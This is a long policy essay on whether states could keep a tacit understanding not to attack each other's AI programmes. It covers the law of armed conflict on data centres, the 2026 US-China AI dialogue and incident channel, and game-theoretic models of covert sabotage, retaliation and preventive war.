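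Whether a data centre makes an effective contribution to military action usually depends on what its computers are doing. Storing military intelligence or running an army's AI would count. The building itself must be in military use, or the attacker must have good evidence that it will be, so a contract with an army is not enough. Amazon, for example, has a large cloud contract with the Pentagon, but American rules generally require contractors to keep military data in the United States or on Defense Department premises. Storing military data at the Gulf sites would have needed special permission, and it is unclear whether anyone gave it, according to Just Security.

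Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) calls the Iranian attacks likely war crimes. Just Security is more cautious, saying that too little is public for a definitive judgement. That caution seems right, because the verdict depends heavily on military use that outsiders cannot see. But state television said that Iran attacked to find out what the sites were for. If that is true, Iran broke the rule that an attacker must establish what a building does before striking it and, in cases of doubt, presume that it is civilian.

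The law also requires a separate judgement about each target. Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*, written after attacks on other infrastructure in the same two wars, explains that a government cannot declare a whole industry a military objective. Borea could not lawfully bomb all of Arden's AI data centres because one of them served Arden's army. Ukraine and Russia also cannot justify attacks on civilian objects as retaliation, since both belong to the 1977 protocol, which forbids such reprisals. Ukraine would have to show that each Yandex site was a military objective.

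The United States claims that an economic object can be a military objective if it helps to sustain the enemy's war effort, as oil exports do by raising money. Most states and commentators reject this view as too broad. American AI companies might have reason to reject it too, since an enemy could use it to justify attacking data centres whose profits and taxes support American military spending.

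Having once trained a military model does not make a data centre a target if it no longer does military work. Possible future use is not enough either. The attacker needs evidence that would convince a reasonable commander that the army will use the site. A cluster training a general-purpose model may produce something that an army later finds useful, but that possibility alone would not justify an attack, though a frightened rival might well think it should.

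### A data centre shared by banks and an army

Suppose Arden and Borea are at war. A building in Borea holds 1,000 server racks. Banks use 900 of them, and Borea's army uses the other 100 to identify targets in images from its drones.

The building is a military objective because the army's racks help Borea fight and losing them would hinder its operations, even though the banks' share is much larger. Most lawyers would treat the whole building as the target, but a minority would limit the target to the army's part if Arden could identify it and strike it alone. The Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* argues that lawyers must assess a data centre's building, servers and data as separate objects.

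Arden must then apply the rule of proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. If Borea's army can switch to copies of its software elsewhere within a minute, the strike would gain Arden little and could justify only a small amount of civilian harm.

Governments and lawyers disagree about which civilian harm to weigh against the military advantage of an attack. The United States and Israel would not count damage to the banks' server racks, because they consider the whole building a military objective. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would count it. All three would count bank employees killed in the building and people harmed nearby.

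Neither view gives much weight to the banks' customers. If they could not reach their accounts for a week, Arden could treat this as an inconvenience and leave it out of the calculation, unless it could foresee physical consequences such as severe hunger. If a hospital relied on the same building, Arden would have to count any deaths it could foresee from the loss of medical services.

Arden must also take feasible precautions to reduce civilian harm. In the ICRC's view, if Arden's hackers could disable the army's 100 racks and leave the banks' racks alone, Arden should do that instead of sending drones. If Borea's army moves out and there is no good reason to expect it to return, the building becomes civilian again. Arden could not rely on last month's intelligence if it had reason to think the army had left.

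So Arden might lawfully destroy a building even if banks owned nine-tenths of the equipment in it. Similarly, a small amount of military work could expose an AI company's whole training site to attack.

### Sabotage that breaks nothing

Suppose instead that Arden's hackers alter the banks' records, or change the weights of a model stored in the building, without breaking any machine or hurting anyone. Much of the law on targets applies only to "attacks" on "objects", and CCDCOE's *Military objectives* notes disagreement about whether an operation that only manipulates data is an attack. It is also unsettled whether data is an object. Lieber Institute's *Accountability for Cyber War Crimes* (2024) raises this question about wipers, which are programs that destroy data. Russian hackers had by then used more than 15 types of wiper in the war against Ukraine. If data is not an object, deleting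 a company's only copy of its model might break no targeting rule, even though smashing the disk that held it could.

A temporary shutdown is also hard to classify. If hackers stopped a cooling system, for example, the computers might switch themselves off safely and work again a week later. According to Just Security, it is unsettled whether a loss of function without physical consequences ever counts as harm when an attacker weighs proportionality.

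The law is even less clear in peacetime. The law of armed conflict does not apply, and corrupting a training run looks very unlike the use of force that the UN Charter prohibits. It may violate other rules, such as the ban on coercive interference in another state's affairs, but governments disagree about how those rules apply to hacking. A state would probably try covert sabotage before bombing, so existing law is weakest against the kind of attack that would probably first test a promise between AI rivals.

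An understanding could cover several acts that the law leaves in doubt.

| Act | Why its legal status is unclear | What an understanding could add |
|---|---|---|
| Altering or deleting model weights or training data | Lawyers dispute whether data is an object, and whether changing it is an attack | Treat any deliberate change as sabotage, in peace and war |
| Stopping power or cooling without lasting damage | A temporary loss of function may not count as harm | Forbid deliberate interruptions, however short |
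| Striking a site because its model may later help an army | The attacker needs reliable evidence of future use, and outsiders seldom have it | Protect named training sites, or agree what evidence would end their protection |
| Striking a site shared by civilian and military users | Governments disagree about whether damage to civilian servers counts | Protect sites whose owners keep military work elsewhere |
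| Striking a site for the money it earns | The United States has a broader view of economic targets than most states | Say that earnings alone never make an AI site a target |

The wording would need to cover results as well as methods. If an understanding banned hacking in wartime but left the rules on physical attack unchanged, Arden could not disable the army's server racks by hacking, the gentler method, but would still be free to bomb the building.

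India and Pakistan set a precedent for naming sites by exchanging lists of their nuclear installations. Keeping military work off protected sites would build on existing law, which requires governments to take feasible steps to shield civilians from the effects of attack. South Korea, for instance, runs a separate data centre for sensitive defence documents, so a North Korean attack on it in 2017 did not affect civilian data. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026), in *Data Centers at War*, stress that peacetime choices about where to put data centres may determine the risk to civilians in war.

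Separating military from civilian computing would be expensive, though. Israel argues that commercial cloud companies give its forces computing power that state-owned data centres could not provide. The American armed forces have used Anthropic's models, and Amazon and Google both have military contracts. If protection depended on keeping military work elsewhere, some of the most important AI sites might not qualify. An enemy could use this overlap to justify an attack. *سایه جنگ بر زیرساختهای هوش مصنوعی منطقه*, an article from Iran's Mehr News Agency, already argues that a data centre serving both the economy and military aims loses its civilian immunity, and it names the UAE's planned AI campus among the possible targets.

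## What have the United States and China agreed about AI so far?

The United States and China have agreed to hold regular talks about the risks of AI and to set up an incident channel, a standing line on which governments warn or question each other about a serious event. In 2024 they said that humans should control any use of nuclear weapons, and an American official says they have since agreed something similar about major military action in general. None of these agreements is known to include a promise not to attack AI programmes.

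| Date and place | Content | Who has confirmed it | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 November 2024, Lima | Humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments | A sentence in each side's account of the meeting |
| Mid-May 2026, Beijing | The governments will hold talks on AI | Both governments | Officials' remarks |
| 20 September 2026, New York | First round of talks, with an American proposal for an incident line | Both confirmed the talks, but at first only the United States spoke of the line | Officials' remarks and a state media report |
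| 25 September 2026, Washington | A regular dialogue and an incident channel | Both governments | Separate summaries, with no joint text known |
| 10 November 2026, New York | Each side will report serious incidents with its own models | The United States, for this detail | A speech by the Treasury Secretary |
| 19 November 2026, Shenzhen | Humans should take part in major military action that uses AI | The United States; China has confirmed only a more general phrase | A television interview |

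No checking method or penalty is publicly known for any of the six.

### From nuclear weapons to regular talks

The Lima statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping is meant only to stop either country from letting software decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. It does not bar a president from ordering an attack on the other country's data centres.

Official talks on AI had already lapsed by then. The last round before 2026 took place in May 2024, according to Xiao (2026) in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that this meeting, held in Geneva, stalled. They advise both governments to send technical experts as well as senior officials.

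During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to resume talks on AI. Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, was the first to disclose the agreement, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed it on 19 May, according to The Standard. The spokesman gave no agenda in his remarks in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In July the dates and participants were still unsettled, according to Quartz.

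Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, finally met on 20 September for 12 hours at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in Manhattan. Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents, but the talks did not cover chip export controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Leaving out the controls probably made it easier to start talking, but left the most immediate dispute about AI to other officials.

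The next day Bessent announced that the two sides had formalised the "USA-China AI Dialogues" and would meet again in Shenzhen in two months, according to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*. China's account, in Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), gave less detail. It confirmed that the teams had discussed AI during their trade consultations and called the exchanges candid and constructive.

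### The dialogue and the incident channel

After Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September, both governments said they would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and set up a channel for incidents. The White House published its fact sheet late that night, and China's foreign ministry issued its own account the next day.

The clearest difference between the two governments' accounts is the name of the talks. The White House called them the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the leaders had agreed to use that term instead of AI, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Bessent had said "AI" only days earlier. The Chinese foreign ministry called the talks the "China-US AI Dialogue", as quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Xinhua,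 China's state news agency, also used "AI" in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

For now, both names seem to refer to the same technology, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. But the choice of word could matter in a promise not to attack. If Arden and Borea promised not to attack each other's "superintelligence programmes", a later government in Arden could argue that Borea had only ordinary AI, which the promise did not cover.

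It is much clearer that the channel exists than how it would work. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what notice each side would owe the other. An investor quoted by The Straits Times asked whether a stolen model, a break-in carried out with AI or a market crash would qualify, and who would staff each end of the line.

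Bessent has given partial answers. In September he said the next step was to define procedures for critical threats, such as uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. On 10 November he told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the channel would let each side quickly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models, according to Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026), which cites the official text. He said the two countries were still creating the channel.

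Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, cites a person on the Chinese negotiating side who said that time had been short and that both countries planned to take up specific issues in November. The commentary suggests that they first define what counts as a major risk, then decide which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information. It also proposes consequences for a side that fails to report, which the two countries have not agreed to.

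United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the next round would take place on 27 November, eight days after the Shenzhen summit. By early December, no result from that round was public, and there was no public sign that the channel had started working. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

So far, American officials have described a channel for accidents and for dangers from third parties. Their examples do not include a deliberate attack by one government on the other's AI programme. The duty to report also seems poorly suited to such attacks. If Borea's hackers spoiled a training run in Arden, Arden's model would have endangered nobody, so Arden might have nothing to report. It might also prefer not to reveal that its security had failed. A non-attack understanding would need a channel on which Arden could ask Borea whether it was responsible.

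### Bessent's account of Shenzhen

The claim about military AI comes from Bessent's interview with CNBC on 20 November, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

The Chinese accounts are compatible with Bessent's but more general. Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported that he had said much the same at the White House in September. The Chinese summary of the Shenzhen meeting also included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option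 to contain chip row*. Xi's phrase could apply equally to a runaway commercial system or a weapon, and it does not commit China to any rule about military operations.

Trump announced "joint guardrails" at a press conference on the same day as the interview, according to the Epoch Times report *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026). This gives Bessent some support because it makes it more likely that the leaders discussed limits of some kind, but it does not establish what Xi accepted.

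Bessent first described the rule as saying that humans should be involved in "any" military decision that AI makes, and later as saying that no "major" military operation should begin without a human. The second version leaves far more decisions to machines. TechRadar points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

Even the broader version would permit an attack on an AI programme if a person approved it. It might rule out attacks in which autonomous hacking agents choose a data centre and break into it without human approval. But if an intelligence agency ran the agents, its government could say that no military operation had taken place. Such an agency would probably carry out any covert sabotage, so the rule would do little to prevent it.

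### Where a promise not to attack could fit

The incident channel would be the easiest part to extend. Each government could add that it will not deliberately cause the kinds of incident it has agreed to report, and will answer if the other asks about one. The definition of "incident" would then have to include interference with a model or the machines it runs on. Negotiators have to define the word anyway, so this would add little text, but it would change the channel's purpose from sharing warnings to restricting conduct.

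Either government could use the dialogue to assure the other privately that it will not attack. Bessent says the dialogue is partly meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), and a government might well misunderstand a rival's intentions towards its data centres. However, Bessent and He run economic policy and do not command the hackers or armed forces that would carry out an attack. Their assurances would be worth little unless both presidents had approved them and told the relevant agencies.

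China's foreign ministry said in September that the two countries would sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications and crisis prevention between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The memorandum would involve people who might receive an order to attack, but its announced subject is military crises, and it is not known to cover AI programmes.

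Trump and Xi have also agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the Beijing summit. The Chinese summary of the Shenzhen meeting mentions an action plan for putting this into practice. In nuclear strategy, stability usually means that neither side expects to gain by striking first, and a non-attack understanding would aim for something close to that for AI. The two governments seem to mean something wider that includes trade, so the phrase alone is not a promise of restraint. The action plan could include such a promise if both governments wanted it.

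The planned exchange of methods for testing advanced models before their release might help indirectly. If Borea learned that Arden tests its models carefully, it might worry less about Arden losing control of them. Borea would still fear domination, though, and knowing Arden's methods would not show it whether Arden follows them.

MacCarthy and Schonander want the talks to remain a modest exchange of technical practice, without negotiation. Once officials start bargaining over promises, they may become less willing to discuss how their own systems fail. But the two governments have no other regular talks devoted to AI, so keeping these purely technical would leave no obvious place to discuss attacks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". His forecast does not rule out a few sentences about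 restraint, which would require much less of either side.

### Chips, hacking and Trump's view of regulation

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new measures also cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese organisations rent computing power, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Bessent said that Nvidia's second-tier H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. Chinese companies have ordered few H200s while they try to develop their own chips, and he thought those efforts were probably many years behind.

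These controls are not sabotage, but they give China less reason to offer restraint. If Bessent is right about Chinese chips, the controls could widen the American lead and so strengthen the fear that might lead China to attack. By agreeing not to attack, China would then give up one way of slowing American AI while the United States kept an effective way of slowing Chinese AI. China could reasonably ask for something in return, perhaps looser controls, but Washington has kept that subject out of the talks.

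Before the new measures, China Daily's editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) argued that Washington was contradicting itself by urging cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports. After the measures, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not resolve the dispute. One option was to let its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States expire as scheduled later in November. The wider trade truce also runs only until 10 January. Xi was milder in Shenzhen, saying that the countries should keep their disagreements from escalating.

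American claims about hacking are another obstacle. In the CNBC interview Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" and said that any AI-based attack comes from them. That is too broad, since agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July. Some attackers may well use Chinese models, but anyone can download many of these, so their use would not show that the Chinese government directed an attack. If American officials blame Beijing for every such attack, they could conclude that China had broken a non-attack promise when it had not. They might also see disrupting Chinese AI developers as self-defence.

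Trump's opposition to global rules may be less of an obstacle to a promise not to attack AI programmes than it sounds. In his speech at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and anything else that might "control or stifle" AI. Interfax-Ukraine reports that he also acknowledged some "bad elements" needing careful management. After the summit, he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations" for safety. A promise not to attack would give American companies some protection from foreign interference without regulating them, so Trump could accept it and still oppose global regulation.

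His view of the race is harder to reconcile with such a promise. "Whoever wins SI wins," he said at the press conference on 20 November. If Chinese leaders agree and expect to lose, they have a reason to disrupt American AI before the race ends. Chan suggests that Trump is more willing to talk because he is confident in the American lead. He might become less willing if the lead shrank.

The talks also depend heavily on Trump and Xi. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump has two years left in office. An analyst at the International Crisis Group expects Democrats in the new Congress to press for tougher chip controls from January.

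## What could keep an unwritten understanding in force?

No court or inspector would enforce an unwritten understanding between Arden and Borea. It would last only if both governments recognised the same rule and each expected to lose more than it gained by breaking it. They could recognise a rule against missile strikes more easily than one against hacking. Whether a government would gain overall by breaking the rule depends on how likely the victim is to catch the attacker, how long the rivalry will last and what the victim can do in return.

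### Rules that nobody discusses

Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) explains how rivals can settle on a limit without discussing it. Schelling, an American economist, called this tacit bargaining, and he began with people who want the same thing. He asked a small, informal sample where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two could not arrange it beforehand. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Many other places would have worked equally well, but each person was looking for the one the other would expect, which Schelling called a focal point.

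Focal points can work even when interests conflict. In another of his games, two players win money only if both say "heads" or both say "tails". Heads pays the first player $3 and the second $2, while tails reverses the amounts. Of the 22 people in the second player's position, 15 said heads, although tails would have paid them more. A rule can therefore hold even if it favours one side, provided no other rule is as obvious.

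Schelling gives the example of poison gas, which armies largely left unused in the Second World War despite little explicit agreement. Enemies might have preferred to allow gas only against soldiers, or only in defence, but "no gas" was simple, and either alternative would have raised questions that they could not settle without talking. He concludes that a tacit limit has to differ in kind from the alternatives. In the Korean War the limit fell between atomic weapons and all others, because no particular size of atomic bomb was an obvious place to stop. Fear of retaliation probably also mattered in both cases, so they do not show that a simple rule is enough.

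### Which limits would be obvious for AI?

A rule against physical strikes is the best candidate for a lasting unwritten understanding. People can usually tell whether a missile has hit a building, and there is no natural stopping place between one missile and ten. The rule also matches the existing legal ban on using force.

The attacks in the Gulf and Russia make it hard to claim that data centres are off limits everywhere. A narrower rule still holds, that governments at peace do not bomb each other's data centres. But they do not bomb each other's car factories either, so this restraint may have nothing to do with a shared view about AI.

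A rule against damaging training runs would also differ in kind from the alternatives, because reading a file is different from changing it. However, Borea would have to learn the rule from Arden's conduct, and such restraint is hard to observe. If Arden's hackers enter a training cluster and change nothing, Borea may never find them. If it does, it may think they were only waiting for orders to do damage.

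One side may therefore have to put the rule into words. Schelling imagines two parachutists who land apart and cannot communicate. If one had idly remarked on the plane that he would head for the highest hill, both would probably go there, even if the other had thought it a stupid idea. Similarly, Arden could announce that it regards any change to a rival's training run as an attack and will make no such changes itself. Even if Borea never replied, it would know which rule Arden had in mind.

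A ban on killing researchers would also be clear, though it would protect only one part of an AI programme. Clear rules about power and cooling are harder to set. An hour without electricity differs only in degree from a week without it, so a limit of one day would have the same weakness as "some gas". So would a rule that allowed attacks only on dangerous projects, because the two sides would disagree about which projects were dangerous.

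Some governments may not want a clear rule. Schelling points out that a state can gain from leaving the limits of a future war uncertain, since its enemy will be more reluctant to start a war that might spread. A government that relies on threats of sabotage to hold back a rival's AI, as governments are expected to do under MAIM, has a similar reason to keep its limits unclear. If Arden knew that Borea would never go beyond hacking, it could concentrate on defending its networks and continue its AI programme.

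### Agreed competition in cyberspace

Governments may already observe one tacit limit on hacking. In *What Is Agreed Competition in Cyberspace?*, Fischerkeller and Harknett (2019) argue that states hack one another continually but stop short of operations with effects equivalent to those of an armed attack. They adapt the idea from Herman Kahn, a Cold War strategist who described "agreed battles" in which enemies accept limits without understanding them in exactly the same way.

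Their evidence is that states have seldom escalated from hacking to armed conflict. They think this is because networks connect everyone, so a state can make large gains from many small operations without risking a war. The record fits their theory, but also Sulmeyer's finding that most such operations have achieved little, which would have given the victims little reason to fight.

This limit would do little to protect an AI programme from sabotage. A hack that made a power station explode would probably cross it, but corrupting a training run would injure nobody and break no machine. Fischerkeller and Harknett say that states have not yet settled which acts below the limit are acceptable. The United States, for example, has not accepted China's theft of intellectual property or Russia's interference in American elections.

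They expect states to work this out through repeated contact, and they favour an American strategy of "persistent engagement", which means continually contesting opponents' operations. Fischerkeller had already warned in *Persistent Engagement and Tacit Bargaining* (2018) that states might see the same operation differently while the rules were still forming. Applied to AI, this approach could mean that Arden sabotaged one of Borea's training runs and watched the response to learn whether such runs were off limits. Borea might consider that project vital to its survival.

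A reply published by Lawfare supports tacit bargaining, with explicit messages where they help, but disputes that agreed competition exists only in cyberspace. Fischerkeller and Harknett think the structure of cyberspace discourages escalation in a way that land, sea and air do not. The disagreement matters for AI because an AI programme includes buildings as well as software. If Borea answered a hack with a drone attack, their theory would give no reason to expect the fighting to stop there.

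They also warn that a lasting imbalance could destabilise the competition. A state that is losing power while its rivals gain it has more reason to escalate deliberately. A country falling steadily behind in AI could be in that position.

### Reciprocity in the trenches

A government that knows a rule still needs a reason to obey it. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, the American political scientist Axelrod (1984) looks for that reason in the prisoner's dilemma. When the same players meet repeatedly, each can punish the other later for turning on it. Axelrod invited experts to submit computer programs that would play the repeated game against one another. The simplest of the 14 entries won. It cooperated on the first move and then copied its opponent's previous move. It won again in a second contest with 62 entries.

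His main historical case is the Western Front in the First World War, where infantry who faced each other for long periods often avoided shooting to kill. Commanders punished spoken truces, so most of this restraint was tacit. One British soldier wrote that his side could easily shell the road the Germans used to bring up their food, but the Germans would then do the same. German snipers sometimes fired at a cottage wall until they had cut a hole in it, to show that they were holding back by choice. When a battalion left the line, its soldiers explained the local rules to their replacements.

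Arden and Borea would also face each other for years, but their hackers could not show their skill as easily as a sniper, who can hit the same wall day after day. A hacker who reveals a way into a data centre helps the owner to close it. An outgoing government might also fail to tell its successor about an unwritten rule.

The artillery had less reason than the infantry to keep the peace, because enemy retaliation was less likely to reach it. Infantrymen gave the gunners' observers small presents and asked them not to start trouble. Intelligence agencies may be in a similar position to the gunners. If Arden's agency spoils a training run, Borea may retaliate against an AI company in Arden rather than the agency.

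Senior officers eventually destroyed the arrangement by ordering raids on enemy trenches. Soldiers could miss on purpose when they fired, but they could not fake a raid, because headquarters expected prisoners or casualties. A president who demanded proof that an agency was disrupting a rival's AI could end tacit restraint in much the same way.

Critics dispute whether the soldiers faced a prisoner's dilemma. The blog post *Joanne Gowa scooped me by 22 years* (2010) discusses this criticism, and one reader objected that it ignored how often the game was repeated. If shooting was dangerous even on a single day, soldiers had a reason to hold back regardless of reciprocity. The same may be true of missile strikes between nuclear powers, which would immediately put the attacker in great danger. Reciprocity matters more for covert sabotage, where an attacker could hope to gain without facing retaliation.

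### When would restraint pay?

Axelrod's basic model leaves out any uncertainty about what the other player did on the last move. Sabotage makes that uncertainty important, so the model needs a chance of detection. Suppose the rivalry between Arden and Borea runs in rounds, each about as long as it takes to train a new model, and Arden is considering a single covert attack. Five quantities affect its decision:

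- T is Arden's payoff in a round when it attacks and Borea does not.
- R is its payoff when both hold back.
- P is its payoff when both attack.
- s is the weight it gives to the next round compared with the present one.
- d is the chance that Borea detects the attack and identifies Arden.

If Borea detects the attack, restraint ends for good and both sides attack in every later round. If it does not, restraint continues.

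By attacking, Arden gains T − R immediately. If Borea catches it, Arden loses R − P in every round that follows. The next round has a weight of s, the one after that s², then s³ and so on, and these weights add up to s/(1 − s). Arden's expected loss is that sum multiplied by R − P and by the chance of detection. Restraint therefore holds when:

T − R ≤ d × s/(1 − s) × (R − P)

Axelrod illustrates the game with T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1. The gain from attacking and the loss in each later round are then both 2, so the condition becomes d ≥ (1 − s)/s.

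The value of s depends partly on how long the contest will last. Suppose Arden would value the next round at 0.9 of the present one if it were sure the contest would continue. If payoffs are zero once the contest ends, s is 0.9 multiplied by the chance that it continues.

| Chance that the contest ends after each round | Weight on the next round (s) | Chance of detection needed (d) |
|---|---|---|
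| 10% | 0.81 | About 23% |
| 25% | 0.675 | About 48% |
| 40% | 0.54 | About 85% |
| 50% | 0.45 | Restraint fails even with certain detection |

These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured the payoffs of attacking a rival's AI programme. With these payoffs, restraint weakens quickly as the contest becomes more likely to end, and no amount of detection is enough to sustain it once the chance of ending exceeds about 44 per cent a round.

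A known finishing date would be worse still. Axelrod explains that if both players know which round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it, because neither can be punished afterwards. Both can foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before either, and so on back to the first round. Arden and Borea may be safer if neither knows when the race will end.

### The problem of a decisive lead

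The model sets all payoffs to zero after the contest ends, which may make restraint look more attractive than it is. If the contest ends because Arden has gained a decisive lead, Borea's payoff could be far below zero. Borea would then have a motive to attack that is missing from the table, because an attack might prevent that outcome.

Political scientists call this a commitment problem. A promise that both sides would like fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows that this can cause a war even if neither side misjudges the other's strength or intentions. Suppose Arden is about to become much stronger. It could promise Borea a generous share of future wealth and influence in return for not attacking now. But Borea knows that Arden can take most of that share back once it is strong, so Borea fights while it still has a good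 chance of winning.

The danger depends on the size and speed of the change. In a version of Powell's model where power shifts only once, a sufficiently patient state will fight if the shift is large compared with the damage war would do. If fighting would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, Borea would attack to prevent a rise of more than 25 percentage points in Arden's chance of winning a war. It would accept a rise from 50 to 70 per cent, but not one from 50 to 80 per cent.

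Patience therefore has opposite effects in the two models. A government that cares about the future holds back when power is stable, because it fears years of retaliation. It has more reason to strike when a rival is about to gain a decisive lead, because it then fears years of domination.

An advantage to striking first creates a similar problem, because a state that waits gives its rival the chance to strike first. Suppose Arden and Borea have each planted hidden access in the other's data centres, and each expects its own access to be discovered soon. Both might prefer to leave the access unused, but each has a reason to use it before losing it.

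In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro summarises a more hopeful argument he made with Alexandre Debs. They argue that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investments a state chooses to make. If the state expects its rivals to see the investment and attack, it does not invest, and peace holds. In their account, preventive war requires uncertainty about what the state is doing. AI does not fit this argument well, because companies also build data centres to make money. Borea could watch Arden build one and still not know whether Arden was seeking a decisive lead, and Arden would be reluctant to give up the profits.

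*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives other reasons to doubt that a state would start a preventive war over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine them attacking a nuclear-armed rival to stop an activity that looks harmless. But the paper adds that if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very rapidly, leaders might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. Disbelief would then stop protecting the understanding just when leaders were most tempted to attack.

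The leading country could try to make its lead less frightening. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States might credibly promise not to abuse a decisive advantage over its rivals if it gained one. It concludes that this would be difficult if the rivals were very confident both that the United States will gain such an advantage and that it wants to abuse it. The paper considers it more realistic that they would remain uncertain, in which case reassurance might be enough to keep them from attacking.

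*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) is more doubtful about promises. It calls a public statement a relatively weak commitment and argues that no realistic commitment between states can change their incentives when survival is at stake. This argument is about promises not to build superintelligence, but it applies equally to promises not to attack. The paper puts more hope in governments recognising that superintelligence could bring war or escape control, whoever built it, which would give each of them a reason not to race.

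The two papers are compatible if promises work only while the danger remains uncertain. In that case, an unwritten understanding would be most useful before anyone comes close to a decisive lead, and neither government could count on it afterwards.

### What could the victim do in return?

Retaliation in kind is the penalty that best fits a tacit rule. If Arden spoils one of Borea's training runs and Borea spoils one of Arden's in return, Arden can easily see what the retaliation is for and how far it will go. Schelling warns that when a state retaliates in a place and manner of its own choosing, its opponent has more trouble recognising where it means to stop.

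But equal retaliation may be too mild. Suppose s is 0.81 and both sides attack for a fixed number of rounds after Borea catches Arden, then return to restraint. Arden would lose less from one round of this than it gained from its original attack, even if Borea were certain to catch it. Two rounds would deter Arden only if the chance of detection were at least about 68 per cent, and three only if it were at least about 50 per cent. According to Axelrod, soldiers on the Western Front commonly answered a serious breach two or three times over.

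Retaliation also deters only if mutual attack is worse for the attacker than mutual restraint, which may not be true of every country. *Against racing to AGI* notes that mutual deterrence would slow both sides' AI development, and Barnett and Scher describe a world in which threats of sabotage keep AI capabilities low everywhere. A government that is losing the race, or that fears AI itself, might welcome such a slowdown, in which case threatening to sabotage its next training run would do little to restrain it.

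Sanctions could hurt even a state that has little AI to attack. They can also be public, so the sanctioned state would not mistake them for a technical fault. But Washington has already used much of this penalty. It limits China's access to advanced chips for reasons other than sabotage, so China cannot escape those limits merely by not attacking American AI. Washington could also threaten to stop sales of the H200 chip, but that would do China little harm at present.

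Offering to relax the limits might be more effective. China would then benefit for as long as it held back, and would lose that benefit if it attacked. But chips are a source of future power, so each sale could strengthen China's bargaining position in the next round. Powell, drawing on earlier work by James Fearon, shows that rivals can keep making such concessions without fighting if each one shifts power only a little, but that a concession that shifts power suddenly and sharply can lead to war. On that reasoning, Washington would do better to relax its limits in small steps than to lift them all at once.

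If China discovered sabotage, it could retaliate by restricting the supply of minerals. But it has already threatened to do this over American chip controls, so American officials might take it for another move in the trade dispute. China would have to explain, at least in private, what it was punishing. Sanctions and mineral bans also hurt the country that imposes them, so the attacker has some reason to expect them not to last.

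The victim could expose the attack instead. This is less of a burden and may persuade allies to join in sanctions. But other governments will want evidence, and publishing it may show the attacker how to avoid detection next time. A company may also object to telling its customers that someone has tampered with its model. A private accusation would keep these secrets and let the attacker stop without humiliation, but it would not damage the attacker's reputation abroad.

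Exposure alone is unlikely to deter a frightened government. It would give a government another reason to avoid a small act of sabotage, but a state that expected to lose its independence would care little about bad publicity.

### Unequal vulnerability and false alarms

Arden and Borea are unlikely to be equally vulnerable. If Borea has a small AI programme, a campaign of mutual sabotage might reduce its payoff only from 3 to 2, while Arden's would fall from 3 to 1. With s at 0.81, a 23 per cent chance of detection would deter Arden, but it would take about 47 per cent to deter Borea, and the understanding would depend on deterring Borea because it has less to lose.

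It is not obvious whether the United States or China would lose more from attacks on AI programmes. The United States has more AI to lose, but China would find it harder to replace damaged chips. If one country decided that its rival had too little AI for retaliation in kind to hurt, it could threaten the rival's power grid or wider economy instead. The penalty would be heavier, but neither side could use the original limit to judge where the retaliation should end.

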